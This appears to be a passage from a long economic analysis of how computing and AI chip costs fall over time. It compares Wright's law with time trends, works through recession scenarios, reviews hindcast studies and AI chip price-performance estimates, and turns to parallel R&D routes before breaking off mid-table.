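### Why the two laws look alike

A time trend, often called Moore's law in this literature whatever the product, has the formula:

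C = C₀e^(−mt)

Wright's law has the formula:

C = BZ^(−w)

C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, and Z is cumulative production, the number of units made so far. The rate m sets how fast cost falls each year, and the Wright exponent w sets how fast it falls with production. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so an exponent of 0.32 gives Wright's 20% drop in cost per doubling.

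Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become identical when production grows exponentially. If Z = Z₀e^(gt), Wright's law turns into:

C = BZ₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

If unit cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost falls exponentially over time at rate m = wg. Data from a period of steady growth will therefore fit a law based on time and a law based on production equally well, and the fitted production exponent will equal m/g whichever law is true.

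*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated both laws for 51 products. The table shows three computing products, with logarithmic rates converted to ordinary percentages.

| Product | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Wright exponent | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
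| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 89% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 44% |
| Hard disks | 19 | 45% | 84% | 0.91 | 47% |

Sahal's m/g gives exponents of 0.70, 0.86 and 0.98 for these products, close to the direct estimates.

Erratic sales do little to show whether progress depends on time or on cumulative production, because cumulative production adds up many years of output and smooths out the swings. Lafond and colleagues showed that the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is roughly the variance of production growth multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average logarithmic growth rate of production. For an industry growing at 40% a year, that reduces the typical swing by about 60%, so if output growth usually strays from its average by 20 percentage points, growth in cumulative production strays by about eight.

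### A recession year under each law

Suppose an industry's output grows by 40% a year and its unit cost falls by 30% a year. The Wright exponent is then:

w = ln(1/0.7) ÷ ln(1.4) = 0.357 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 1.06

If the industry makes 100 units this year and has always grown by 40% a year, its cumulative production is 350 units. In a normal year it would make another 140, raising the total by 40% to 490. If a recession instead cuts output by 20% to 80 units, the total still rises by 23%, to 430. Under Wright's law, this multiplies cost by 1.23^(−1.06), or 0.80, so cost falls by 20% instead of 30%. Cost keeps falling because manufacturers still learn from the 80 units they make, but it ends the year 15% above its old trend, a delay of less than five months. With the DRAM figures in the table above, the same drop in output would slow the yearly fall in cost from about 35% to 20%.

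How far cost would then be above its earlier trend depends on whether output returns to its old path. The table shows the gap in each case.

| | Time trend | Wright's law, output back on its old path | Wright's law, output grows 40% a year from its lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of recession year | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| One year later | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Two years later | 0% | 7% | 40% |
| Five years later | 0% | 2% | 64% |

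Under Wright's law, a slow recovery does far more harm than the recession itself. If output returns to its pre-recession trend, the delay in progress fades, because the 60 missing units soon become a tiny share of everything the industry has made. In Kurzweil's model, by contrast, even a brief cut in resources leaves a small permanent delay. If output only resumes its old growth rate, the delay under Wright's law grows until it reaches about 20 months, which is how long output takes to regain the level it would have reached in the recession year.

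A related theory gives a much worse forecast. C. Goddard argued in 1982 that costs fall because of economies of scale, so they depend on each year's output rather than the cumulative total. Exponential growth hides this difference too, and the exponent would again be 1.06. In the recession year, however, cost would rise by 27%.

### What the forecasting tests found

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare the theories. Hindcasts are forecasts made only from old data and then checked against what happened. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year in each series, they fitted the competing formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

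Wright's law did best, but the time trend was close behind, and the difference was only on the edge of statistical significance. The gap between the laws was about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Goddard's formula was clearly worse over short periods, which suggests that experience matters, not just the scale of current production. A formula by Nordhaus that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Time and cumulative production rise together, so a regression can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

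This near-tie is weak evidence about recessions because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series, and annual production rarely fell by much. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few exceptions to exponential growth to tell the laws apart.

The 2017 study used a different statistical model, in which each year's unexpected change carries over into later years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) had made the same assumption for time trends. The 2017 study made forecasts up to 20 years ahead, usually from six years of data. Its Wright's law forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

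Lafond and colleagues also included only products whose output grew over the whole period. The effect of a single recession would also be hard to detect in the chip data. In a typical year, transistor costs differed from either law's predictions by a factor of about 1.25 and DRAM costs by a factor of nearly 1.5, so a recession that left costs 15% above trend would not stand out. Many of the series also record prices rather than costs, so changes in profit margins can distort them.

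Other researchers disagree about which law is better. Stephan Alberth (2008) found that experience curves forecast far better than time trends. Christopher Magee and co-authors (2016) found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially, although they measured experience by patents rather than units produced. Jeffrey Funk and Magee also documented large improvements in technologies that had barely entered production.

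*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both laws tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, as did experts. This weakness may matter more for forecasting than the choice between the laws.

### Cheaper products also sell more

Even a perfect match between cost and cumulative production would not show that production lowers cost. Customers buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, so falling costs also raise production. A later model by Nordhaus includes both effects:

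cost: C = C₀Z^(−b)e^(−at)

demand: Q = D₀C^(−ε)e^(dt)

The exponent b is the true effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost falls with time alone. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%. If price equals cost and everything grows exponentially, a researcher who compares cost with cumulative production will find this exponent:

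w = (a + bd) ÷ (aε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero, and cost falls by 30% a year for other reasons. If ε is 0.8 and demand would have grown by 5% a year anyway, output grows by 40% a year. The researcher will find an exponent of 1.06, the same as in the recession example, even though the true value is zero. In this industry, cost would keep falling by 30% a year even if sales collapsed.

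To measure how production affects costs, researchers need a change in production that falling costs did not cause. A war can be a cleaner test than a recession, which affects margins, wages and research budgets as well as production.

### The Second World War as an experiment

American military orders rose enormously in the early 1940s, then levelled off and fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this rise and fall to separate the effects of time and experience. Military needs drove demand much more than prices did. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which oversaw war industry, put speed of delivery first among its rules for placing contracts, and price was no longer on the list. Because production did not grow exponentially throughout the war, experience was also less closely tied to time than in most peacetime data.

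The study's clearest case is the M-20 armoured car, which Ford began making in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling. This counts against Goddard's theory, under which lower output should have raised costs, but it fits both Wright's law and a time trend.

To separate the effect of time from the effect of production, Lafond and colleagues pooled data on many products in each of three datasets. They estimated how much of the monthly change in cost was associated with growth in experience and how much occurred regardless of that growth.

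| Data | Coverage | Fall in cost per month | Share due to time | Fall per doubling of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
| Unit cost | 523 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices | 7 procurement categories | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

In the labour data, for example, experience grew by about 20% a month and had an exponent of 0.217. Multiplying the two gives the fall due to experience, 4.4% a month, and the remaining 2.2% is the time trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

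In the recession example, if time accounts for 33% to 60% of progress, cost would fall by 23% to 26% in the recession year, compared with 20% under a pure Wright's law and 30% under a pure time trend.

The estimated effect of experience is much more robust in the labour data than in the contract prices. In their *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each series have its own time trend. The effect hardly changed in the labour data but disappeared from the contract prices, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. The results also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which the researchers had to estimate, but doubling or halving their figures would not change the main conclusion.

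Studies of single factories give mixed results. Kazuhiro Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber and found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. Peter Thompson found that earlier researchers had overestimated learning in the construction of Liberty cargo ships, because much of the gain came from additional equipment. If investment drove the gains, a recession could slow progress by cutting investment, even if experience itself had little effect.

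A recession could also slow the improvement captured by the time trend. In the regressions, this trend covers all improvement not associated with a product's own cumulative production, such as gains from knowledge developed in other industries. It may also include the effects of some research, which grew very fast during the war and which the study could not measure for each product. These improvements will continue through a recession only if the work behind them continues, as it largely did at Intel in past slumps.

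### From armoured cars to chips

Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas chipmakers replace their products every few years. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) examined whether what companies learn from making one generation of chips carries over to the next. They used individual companies' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992.

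Within a generation of chips, costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled, the same rate that Wright found for aircraft. Chipmakers learn mainly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a chip's life, a factory may throw away as much as 90% of its output, but with experience that share can fall below 10%. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from one more chip made by another company, but it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. A slump that hits one country's manufacturers therefore doesn't stop them from learning, as long as companies elsewhere keep producing.

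Learning carried over weakly from one generation of memory chips to the next, with marginally significant effects in only two of the seven generations. If this is still true, much of the experience a company misses in a slump would soon have become obsolete anyway, so a recession would delay yield improvements in current chips but do little direct harm to the next generation. However, the data end in 1992 and cover only memory, so they are a rough guide to today's processors.

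*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip factories to deliberate work on improving yields and reducing costs, not to production volume as such. A company that keeps its engineers on this work during a slump may lose less progress than Wright's law predicts, while one that lays them off may lose more, even if its production soon recovers.

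Measuring production in transistors also makes Wright's law partly circular, because better technology itself raises the number of transistors made. Suppose that chip sales drop by 20% in a year when a new generation puts 41% more transistors on each chip. The industry then makes 13% more transistors than the year before, but only because the technology has improved. With the transistor figures from the 2017 study, Wright's law predicts that the cost per transistor will fall by 29% that year, compared with 39% in a normal year.

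If the recession delayed the new generation, transistor output would fall by the full 20%, and Wright's law would still predict a 23% fall in cost. That prediction is probably too optimistic, because in Flamm's account of chip costs, most of the long-run decline comes from fitting more components into the same area of silicon. Without a new generation, manufacturers would have to get nearly all of the 23% reduction from better yields, cheaper processing and improved designs.

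## How are trend forecasts of computing built and tested?

Most forecasts of computing do not include production. The forecaster fits a trend to past improvements and extends it, which assumes that computers get cheaper as time passes. The forecast then accounts for recessions only as one possible source of error. Its implications for a downturn depend on how large an error the forecaster allows for and whether they treat a lost year of progress as permanent.

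### Choosing what to measure

A forecaster first chooses a measure of performance. For AI chips, this is usually the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet divided by the price. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because shorter numbers are faster to process, though less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers throughout. This makes old and new chips comparable, but it can understate the speed of modern AI training, which typically uses shorter numbers.

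Comparing speeds measured at different levels of numerical precision makes progress look faster than it was. In 2024 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, presented a thousandfold gain in speed over eight years, which is 138% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that this compares 16-bit speed in 2016 with 4-bit speed in 2024. The 2024 figure also relies on a feature that skips zeros, which can double the speed on suitable data. If each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, and skipping zeros doubles it again, these changes account for a factor of eight, and the remaining gain is about 84% a year. Chipmakers cannot keep reducing the number of bits for long, since only four are left.

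Chips also need more than speed. For NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year between 2007 and 2025, but memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) per dollar grew by only 8% a year. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data would have gained far less than the 41% rate suggests. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which takes account of memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

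Errors in price and speed data hardly show on a century-long chart, but they can completely hide a few years of progress. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, describes finding conflicting prices and speeds almost everywhere while checking the recent trend for AI Impacts.

### Choosing which machines count

Forecasters next choose which machines to include. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. In 2022 it estimated that their price-performance had doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in notable machine-learning projects, and 2.95 years for the 57 that had the best price-performance of their month.

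Over ten years, price-performance grows 28-fold with the shortest of these doubling times and about tenfold with the longest. Epoch AI chose roughly 2.5 years, partly because it suspected that machine-learning laboratories had switched to better GPUs over time. In that case, the faster trend would reflect a change in what the laboratories bought as well as technical progress.

This kind of study counts each chip model equally, whether the manufacturer sold a thousand or a million. Weighting each model by how much buyers spent on it would describe the typical purchase better, but the result would then depend on buyers' decisions as well as on the chips.

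### Adjusting for inflation

If prices in general rise by 3% and a chip's price stays the same, the chip has become about 3% cheaper in real terms. Adjusting for inflation with an index of computer prices would obscure the decline, because the index would fall along with the cost the forecaster is trying to measure. Our World in Data's staff debated which index to use, since nobody publishes a comprehensive one for AI goods and services. They settled on US consumer prices, which at least allow a comparison with what else a buyer could have done with the money.

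Epoch AI has changed how it calculates hardware prices. For an earlier estimate, published in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), it divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, to include the cost of the surrounding equipment, and adjusted the result with a producer price index for the data industry. Its newest estimate uses the price of the chip alone and adjusts it with consumer prices. This adjustment has a small effect over a short period, raising growth from 45% to 49% a year.

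### Fitting and extending the line

The forecaster then takes the logarithm of price-performance, P, and fits a straight line:

ln P = a + bt

The slope b gives a yearly growth rate of e^b − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ b. A slope of 0.4, for example, means growth of 49% a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years. Extending this line by five years gives a forecast that price-performance will grow by a factor of e^(0.4 × 5), or 7.4.

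Doubling times become misleading when progress is very slow, because they can make a precise measurement look useless. Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)* tracked the advertised prices of computer parts in Canadian shops, with updates until January 2021. The last estimate for motherboards, including their processors, was a doubling time of 1,564 months, give or take 5,180. Converted back to a slope, this is 0.008 doublings a year, give or take 0.025, which is a fairly precise measurement showing that progress had almost stopped. The fit discounts older prices, with a memory of 18 months. This short memory makes the fit quick to detect a change of trend, but also sensitive to temporary changes in price. For instance, Blok's figures for hard disks broke from their exponential trend in late 2011, when floods in Thailand disrupted production.

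The last step is to calculate an error range for the forecast. Forecasters often give only the uncertainty in the slope of the past trend, but even if they knew the slope exactly, next year's progress could be unusually fast or slow. The range has to include both kinds of error.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond derived such a range from a simple model, the random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, the model is:

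y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, y changes by an average step μ plus a random shock n. The step μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Each change is added to the previous year's value, so shocks accumulate.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the most recent yearly changes and assume that cost will keep changing at that rate. In the basic model, the variance of the forecast error is approximately:

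K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so τ years of shocks have a variance of K²τ. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend. The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate accumulates over τ years to τ times its size, so its variance becomes K²τ²/m.

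Suppose K is 0.2 and a forecaster uses 12 yearly changes to look five years ahead. The variance is:

0.2² × (5 + 25/12) = 0.283

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 0.53. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.53, or about 1.7. If the central forecast is 7.4-fold growth in price-performance, the range within one standard deviation is about 4.3-fold to 12.6-fold. About a third of outcomes should fall outside that range.

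More past data reduces only the second term. Even with an unlimited record of the same process, one standard deviation would be a factor of 1.56, because the forecaster would know the trend exactly but not the next five years' shocks.

#### Shocks that carry over

In practice, bad years tend to follow bad years. Farmer and Lafond therefore extended the model so that each year's change also includes a fraction, θ, of the previous year's new shock. They estimated θ at 0.63 for all technologies together. In the example, this correction widens one standard deviation from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.0. The range should be slightly wider than that, because a forecaster must also estimate K from a small number of years.

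The right correction for computing may be smaller. Farmer and Lafond separately estimate θ at 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM and −0.15 for hard disks, but warn that estimates from such short series are unreliable. Some of the apparent carry-over may also arise because many of the figures are calendar-year averages, and averaging can make independent shocks look related.

### Testing the model on past data

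Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they estimated the trend from every six-year run of data and forecast costs for the later years in the data. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the actual squared errors were about twice what the basic model predicted. With θ set to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit these same errors, so the match in average size is not an independent test. It is more impressive that a single value worked at so many horizons, and that the distribution of errors also had the predicted shape.

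They also found that using more past data made forecasts more accurate, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If trends often changed abruptly, old data would eventually make forecasts worse. Some trends in the data did change abruptly, but not often enough to outweigh the benefit of a longer record.

The test was probably easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that did not improve significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to remove. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in the longest forecasts, though the evidence for this bias is weak for forecasts of up to 11 years.

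Only four of the 53 technologies are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Most are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the severe recession of 1973–75. Many of the hindcasts are therefore weak evidence of how technologies fare in a deep downturn.

### What happens after a year without progress?

Suppose price-performance grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.4 a year and K is again 0.2. In a year without progress, growth falls 0.4 short of the trend, a shock of two standard deviations. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, a shock at least this bad should happen about once every 44 years.

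In the random walk model, the loss is expected to be permanent. The next forecast starts from the actual level and continues at the old rate, so forecast price-performance stays a factor of 1.49 below its earlier path. An unusually good year could make up the difference, but in this model a bad year doesn't make one more likely.

A forecaster who updates the trend will predict an even larger gap. If growth was 0.4 in the other 11 years, the new 12-year average is 0.37. Five years after the pause, the updated forecast is a factor of 1.76 below the original one, even if the true trend has not changed. The average yearly change equals the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last data points. A forecast made at the bottom of a slump will therefore be too pessimistic if the slump was temporary.

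The loss would be larger if shocks carried over from one year to the next. With θ at 0.63, a shock that lowers growth by 0.4 in one year lowers growth by another 0.25 the next year, and the permanent gap grows to a factor of 1.92.

#### A model that returns to its trend

The older way of fitting a trend leads to the opposite prediction:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

In this model, each year's error, e, is a temporary departure from a fixed trend line. After a year without progress, the model predicts that price-performance will return to the line the next year, growing by a factor of 2.2 instead of the usual 1.49. This is the statistical version of Kurzweil's view that the economy "snaps back" after a recession.

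The two models give different forecasts only when past data depart from a straight line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk made more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Most of their series were too short to test formally whether shocks are permanent, so their result is only moderate evidence against a full recovery from shocks.

Real shocks probably cause both temporary and lasting losses. Price-performance should recover much of the loss from higher margins, but not the loss from a company laying off chip designers. Neither model can separate the two kinds of loss.

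Neither model allows for a recession that permanently changes the rate of progress, although any such change in Farmer and Lafond's data added to the errors they measured.

#### How unusual is such a year?

The answer depends heavily on the product. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three computing products. The last column gives one standard deviation of a five-year forecast in the basic model, calculated from each product's full record.

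| Product | Yearly trend in log cost | K | A year without progress, in standard deviations | Five-year error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.1 | factor of 1.8 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.2 | factor of 2.5 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |

The model predicts a year with no fall in cost about once every eight or nine years for DRAM, with or without a recession, and about once every 50 years for transistors. Much of the variation in DRAM prices comes from changing margins, so DRAM's high K does not mean that memory technology advances erratically.

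Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.32 for a technology whose cost falls at a rate of 0.4 a year, so a year without progress is a shock of only 1.2 standard deviations. The K of 0.2 in the example therefore describes an unusually steady technology.

### How fast do AI chips improve?

Recent estimates for AI chips differ by more than their error ranges might suggest. The table converts them to yearly growth in price-performance and lists the U.S. recessions in each period, using NBER's dates.

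| Estimate | Chips counted | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Recessions in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs released 2006–21, 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.5 years | 2007–09, 2020 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released 2007–25, 32-bit speed | 31% | 2.5 years | 2007–09, 2020 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years | 2007–09, 2020 |
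| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 types of AI chip, weighted by spending in 2023–25 | 49% | 1.7 years | none |

#### NVIDIA's datacenter chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 GPUs that NVIDIA made for data centres. They chose one company and one type of chip because most AI developers use these chips, and because the mix of gaming, office and data-centre chips in a broader sample can change over time. They found launch prices for 68 of the GPUs. These prices are only a rough guide to what buyers paid, because large customers negotiate their own deals. The growth rates are not adjusted for inflation; doing so would raise them slightly.

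Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit figure of 41% a year is well above the 30% they cite from Epoch AI's earlier work. They attribute the gap partly to the variety of chips in Epoch AI's data and partly to the treatment of tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying grids of numbers. Epoch AI analysed tensor cores separately from a chip's ordinary processing units, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster, arguing that the two compete for space on the same chip.

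With this choice, the trend describes the past better but is harder to extend. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain spread evenly over 18 years is 14% a year. A forecaster who extends the whole trend assumes that engineers will find similar gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because several recent improvements, such as using shorter numbers and joining two chips together, may soon bring diminishing returns.

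Performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly for NVIDIA's top GPU of each year than for the full range of GPUs. The top GPUs' speed grew faster, but their price also rose faster, by 23% a year compared with 15%.

#### The chips that companies bought

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI divided the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 through 2025 by what buyers spent on them. To compare chips that use different precisions, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of its numbers therefore doesn't improve its result on this measure.

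Price-performance grew by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who used only the first period would predict an increase of a third over five years, while one who used only the second would predict a 32-fold increase.

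The later surge came largely from buyers switching to newer chips. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar at the end of 2025 as the older H100. If buyers had split their spending equally between the two and then moved it all to the GB300, average performance per dollar would have risen by 40% without any new chip going on sale.

Google's TPU v6e, which Google designed mainly for its own use, entered the data in the third quarter of 2024 and still had the best price-performance at the end of 2025. Over those five quarters, the best price-performance available barely changed, while that of the average purchase more than doubled. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what they cost Google, without the large margin that NVIDIA charges its customers. Even so, a steep rise in the purchase trend does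 not necessarily mean that the best available price-performance improved.

Epoch AI's method would also misrepresent some effects of a slump. Except for the H100 line, it uses a single price for each chip, before adjusting for inflation, for as long as the chip is on sale. If a glut forced manufacturers to offer discounts, buyers would get more for their money but the series would not show it. If buyers postponed their move to a new generation, the series would show slower progress even though the new chips were available.

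In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the growth rate as 49% a year. Its sales data stop at the end of 2025, so the estimate does not cover the steepest part of the memory shortage.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the trend in 2023–25, so a forecast needs a wider range. Three yearly averages give only two yearly changes, gains of 23% and 91%. Even if a forecaster knew that K was 0.2, basing a five-year forecast on two changes instead of 12 would widen one standard deviation from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.3. Two changes are also too few to estimate K with any confidence.

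### Trends without recessions

The United States had no recession in 2023–25, and spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $60 billion in the last. The 49% trend was therefore measured entirely during an economic expansion and an AI boom.

The price-performance of AI chips was flat at the start because most spending went on the H100, whose price changed little, and the next generation had not yet arrived. Worldwide chip sales also fell in 2023, which could be mistaken for the cause, but quarterly spending on AI chips quadrupled that year. If the United States had been in recession at the time, the plateau would have looked like strong evidence that recessions stop progress.

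The longer data series include recessions but contain little information about them. Epoch AI's GPU data cover the Great Recession and the two-month recession of 2020, which together take up about a tenth of the period. Epoch AI fitted a single line to all 16 years, so any slowdown during the recessions would have lowered the average rate of improvement only slightly. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data cover the same recessions, but only four of their 102 GPUs belong to the generation NVIDIA was selling before 2010. Blok's last estimates give a lot of weight to 2020, when the pandemic was also affecting supply and demand for computer parts.

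A forecaster could try to measure the effect of recessions directly by giving them their own term:

yearly growth = b + cR + shock

R is 1 in a recession year and 0 in any other year, so c is the amount that a recession adds to or subtracts from growth. If the data contain no recessions, R is always 0 and c could have any value, so even a perfect fit to data from an expansion is consistent with a recession having no effect or stopping progress completely.

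A single recession helps very little. With r recession years and s other years, the standard error of c is:

K × √(1/r + 1/s)

For one recession year among 12 and a K of 0.2, the standard error is 0.21. By the usual standard, an effect must be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance. At a trend of 0.4, a forecaster could therefore detect the recession's effect only if it wiped out slightly more than a full year's progress. With 40 years of data that include six recession years, the smallest detectable loss falls to about 0.18, a little less than half a year's progress. But the underlying trend may well have changed during those 40 years, and the effect of cancelled designs would appear a year or two after the recession, when R is already back to 0.

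Lafond and colleagues found the same problem with Wright's law. The more steadily production has grown, the less precisely a forecaster can estimate its effect on cost.

If recessions do slow progress, a trend fitted to an expansion is also likely to be slightly too steep. Suppose the natural log of price-performance grows by 0.4 a year in expansions and half that in recessions. The United States was in recession for about 15% of the time between 1945 and 2006, so the long-run average would be 0.37. Extending the expansion trend for ten years would then overestimate price-performance by a factor of 1.35. That error is well within the normal range for a ten-year forecast, so it would be hard to notice afterwards.

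Such a trend is still a useful baseline for judging a later recession, because the forecast comes with a range of errors to expect whether or not there is a recession. Hindcasts could provide a better test. Researchers would compare forecasts that ran into a recession with forecasts of the same length that did not, and see whether progress fell short more often in the first group. Farmer and Lafond pooled their forecasts by length and did not make this comparison. They had only four hardware series, and a fair test for computing would need more data.

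## Do parallel technical routes keep progress going?

Trend forecasts assume that computing will keep improving, although every technology behind the trend has limits. Jurvetson explains how improvement can continue with a succession of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly while engineers learn to build it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Engineers develop several technologies at once, so when one levels off, another is ready to replace it. This could also help in a recession, because if a company abandons one technology, other technologies are still being developed elsewhere.

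Developing several technologies in parallel protects well against one of them failing, but much less well against a shortage of money, which can stop several at once.

### Overlapping technologies

Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven stages. The table gives the dates of the devices in his data.

| Technology | Dates | Overlap with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Manual arithmetic | until about 1900 | |
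| Mechanical | about 1623–1945 | centuries |
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | 43 years |
| Relays | 1939–1944 | 5 years |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 | 2 years |
| Transistors | 1956–1979 | 5 years |
| Microprocessors | from 1971 | 8 years |

Each technology appeared before the previous one was gone, as Jurvetson's argument requires. But overlap does not guarantee progress. Mechanical and electromechanical machines coexisted for over 40 years while the cost of computing barely fell.

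On Jurvetson's 2023 chart, the record for price-performance passes from general-purpose processors to GPUs, and then to custom AI chips. GPUs are a good example of a useful parallel route. They had their own market in video games, so their development did not depend on sales of general-purpose processors.

The recent moves from ordinary processors to GPUs and custom AI chips rearranged silicon transistors, whereas earlier moves, such as the one from vacuum tubes to transistors, introduced a different physical device. A new arrangement helps when one design reaches its limits, but if transistors stopped improving, progress on all three kinds of chip would slow.

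### Improvements that multiply

Some technical routes don't compete with each other at all. Smaller components and a better circuit layout can both improve the same chip, and their effects multiply. In 1975, components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the gain into three factors:

32 (density from finer lines) × 20 (chip area) × about 100 (design) ≈ 65,000

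Lines on the chip narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. The design factor covers everything that finer lines and larger chips do not explain. For instance, engineers had reduced the area taken up by wiring and by the gaps that isolate components.

Components per chip doubled 16 times in 16 years, with finer lines providing 5.0 of those doublings, larger chips 4.3 and design 6.7. If a slump had stopped lines from getting finer for one year while the other two improvements continued at their average rates, components per chip would have grown by 61% that year instead of doubling. Losing one of several improvements that multiply together always slows progress but never stops it, whereas losing one of several competing routes has no effect if another route works and stops progress if none does.

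Moore thought the design factor was nearly exhausted, because the 1975 chip already packed its memory cells about as tightly as possible. He allowed for at most another fourfold gain and therefore predicted the doubling time would lengthen to about two years. Flamm points out that the industry did better than he predicted, partly because memory chip designers found more ways to save space.

### How many routes are worth paying for?

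In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) studied when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs. He concluded that doing so makes most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

In a 1961 article, Nelson illustrated the theory with a fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines this example in detail. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design that needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one if it has one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month until completion.

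| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

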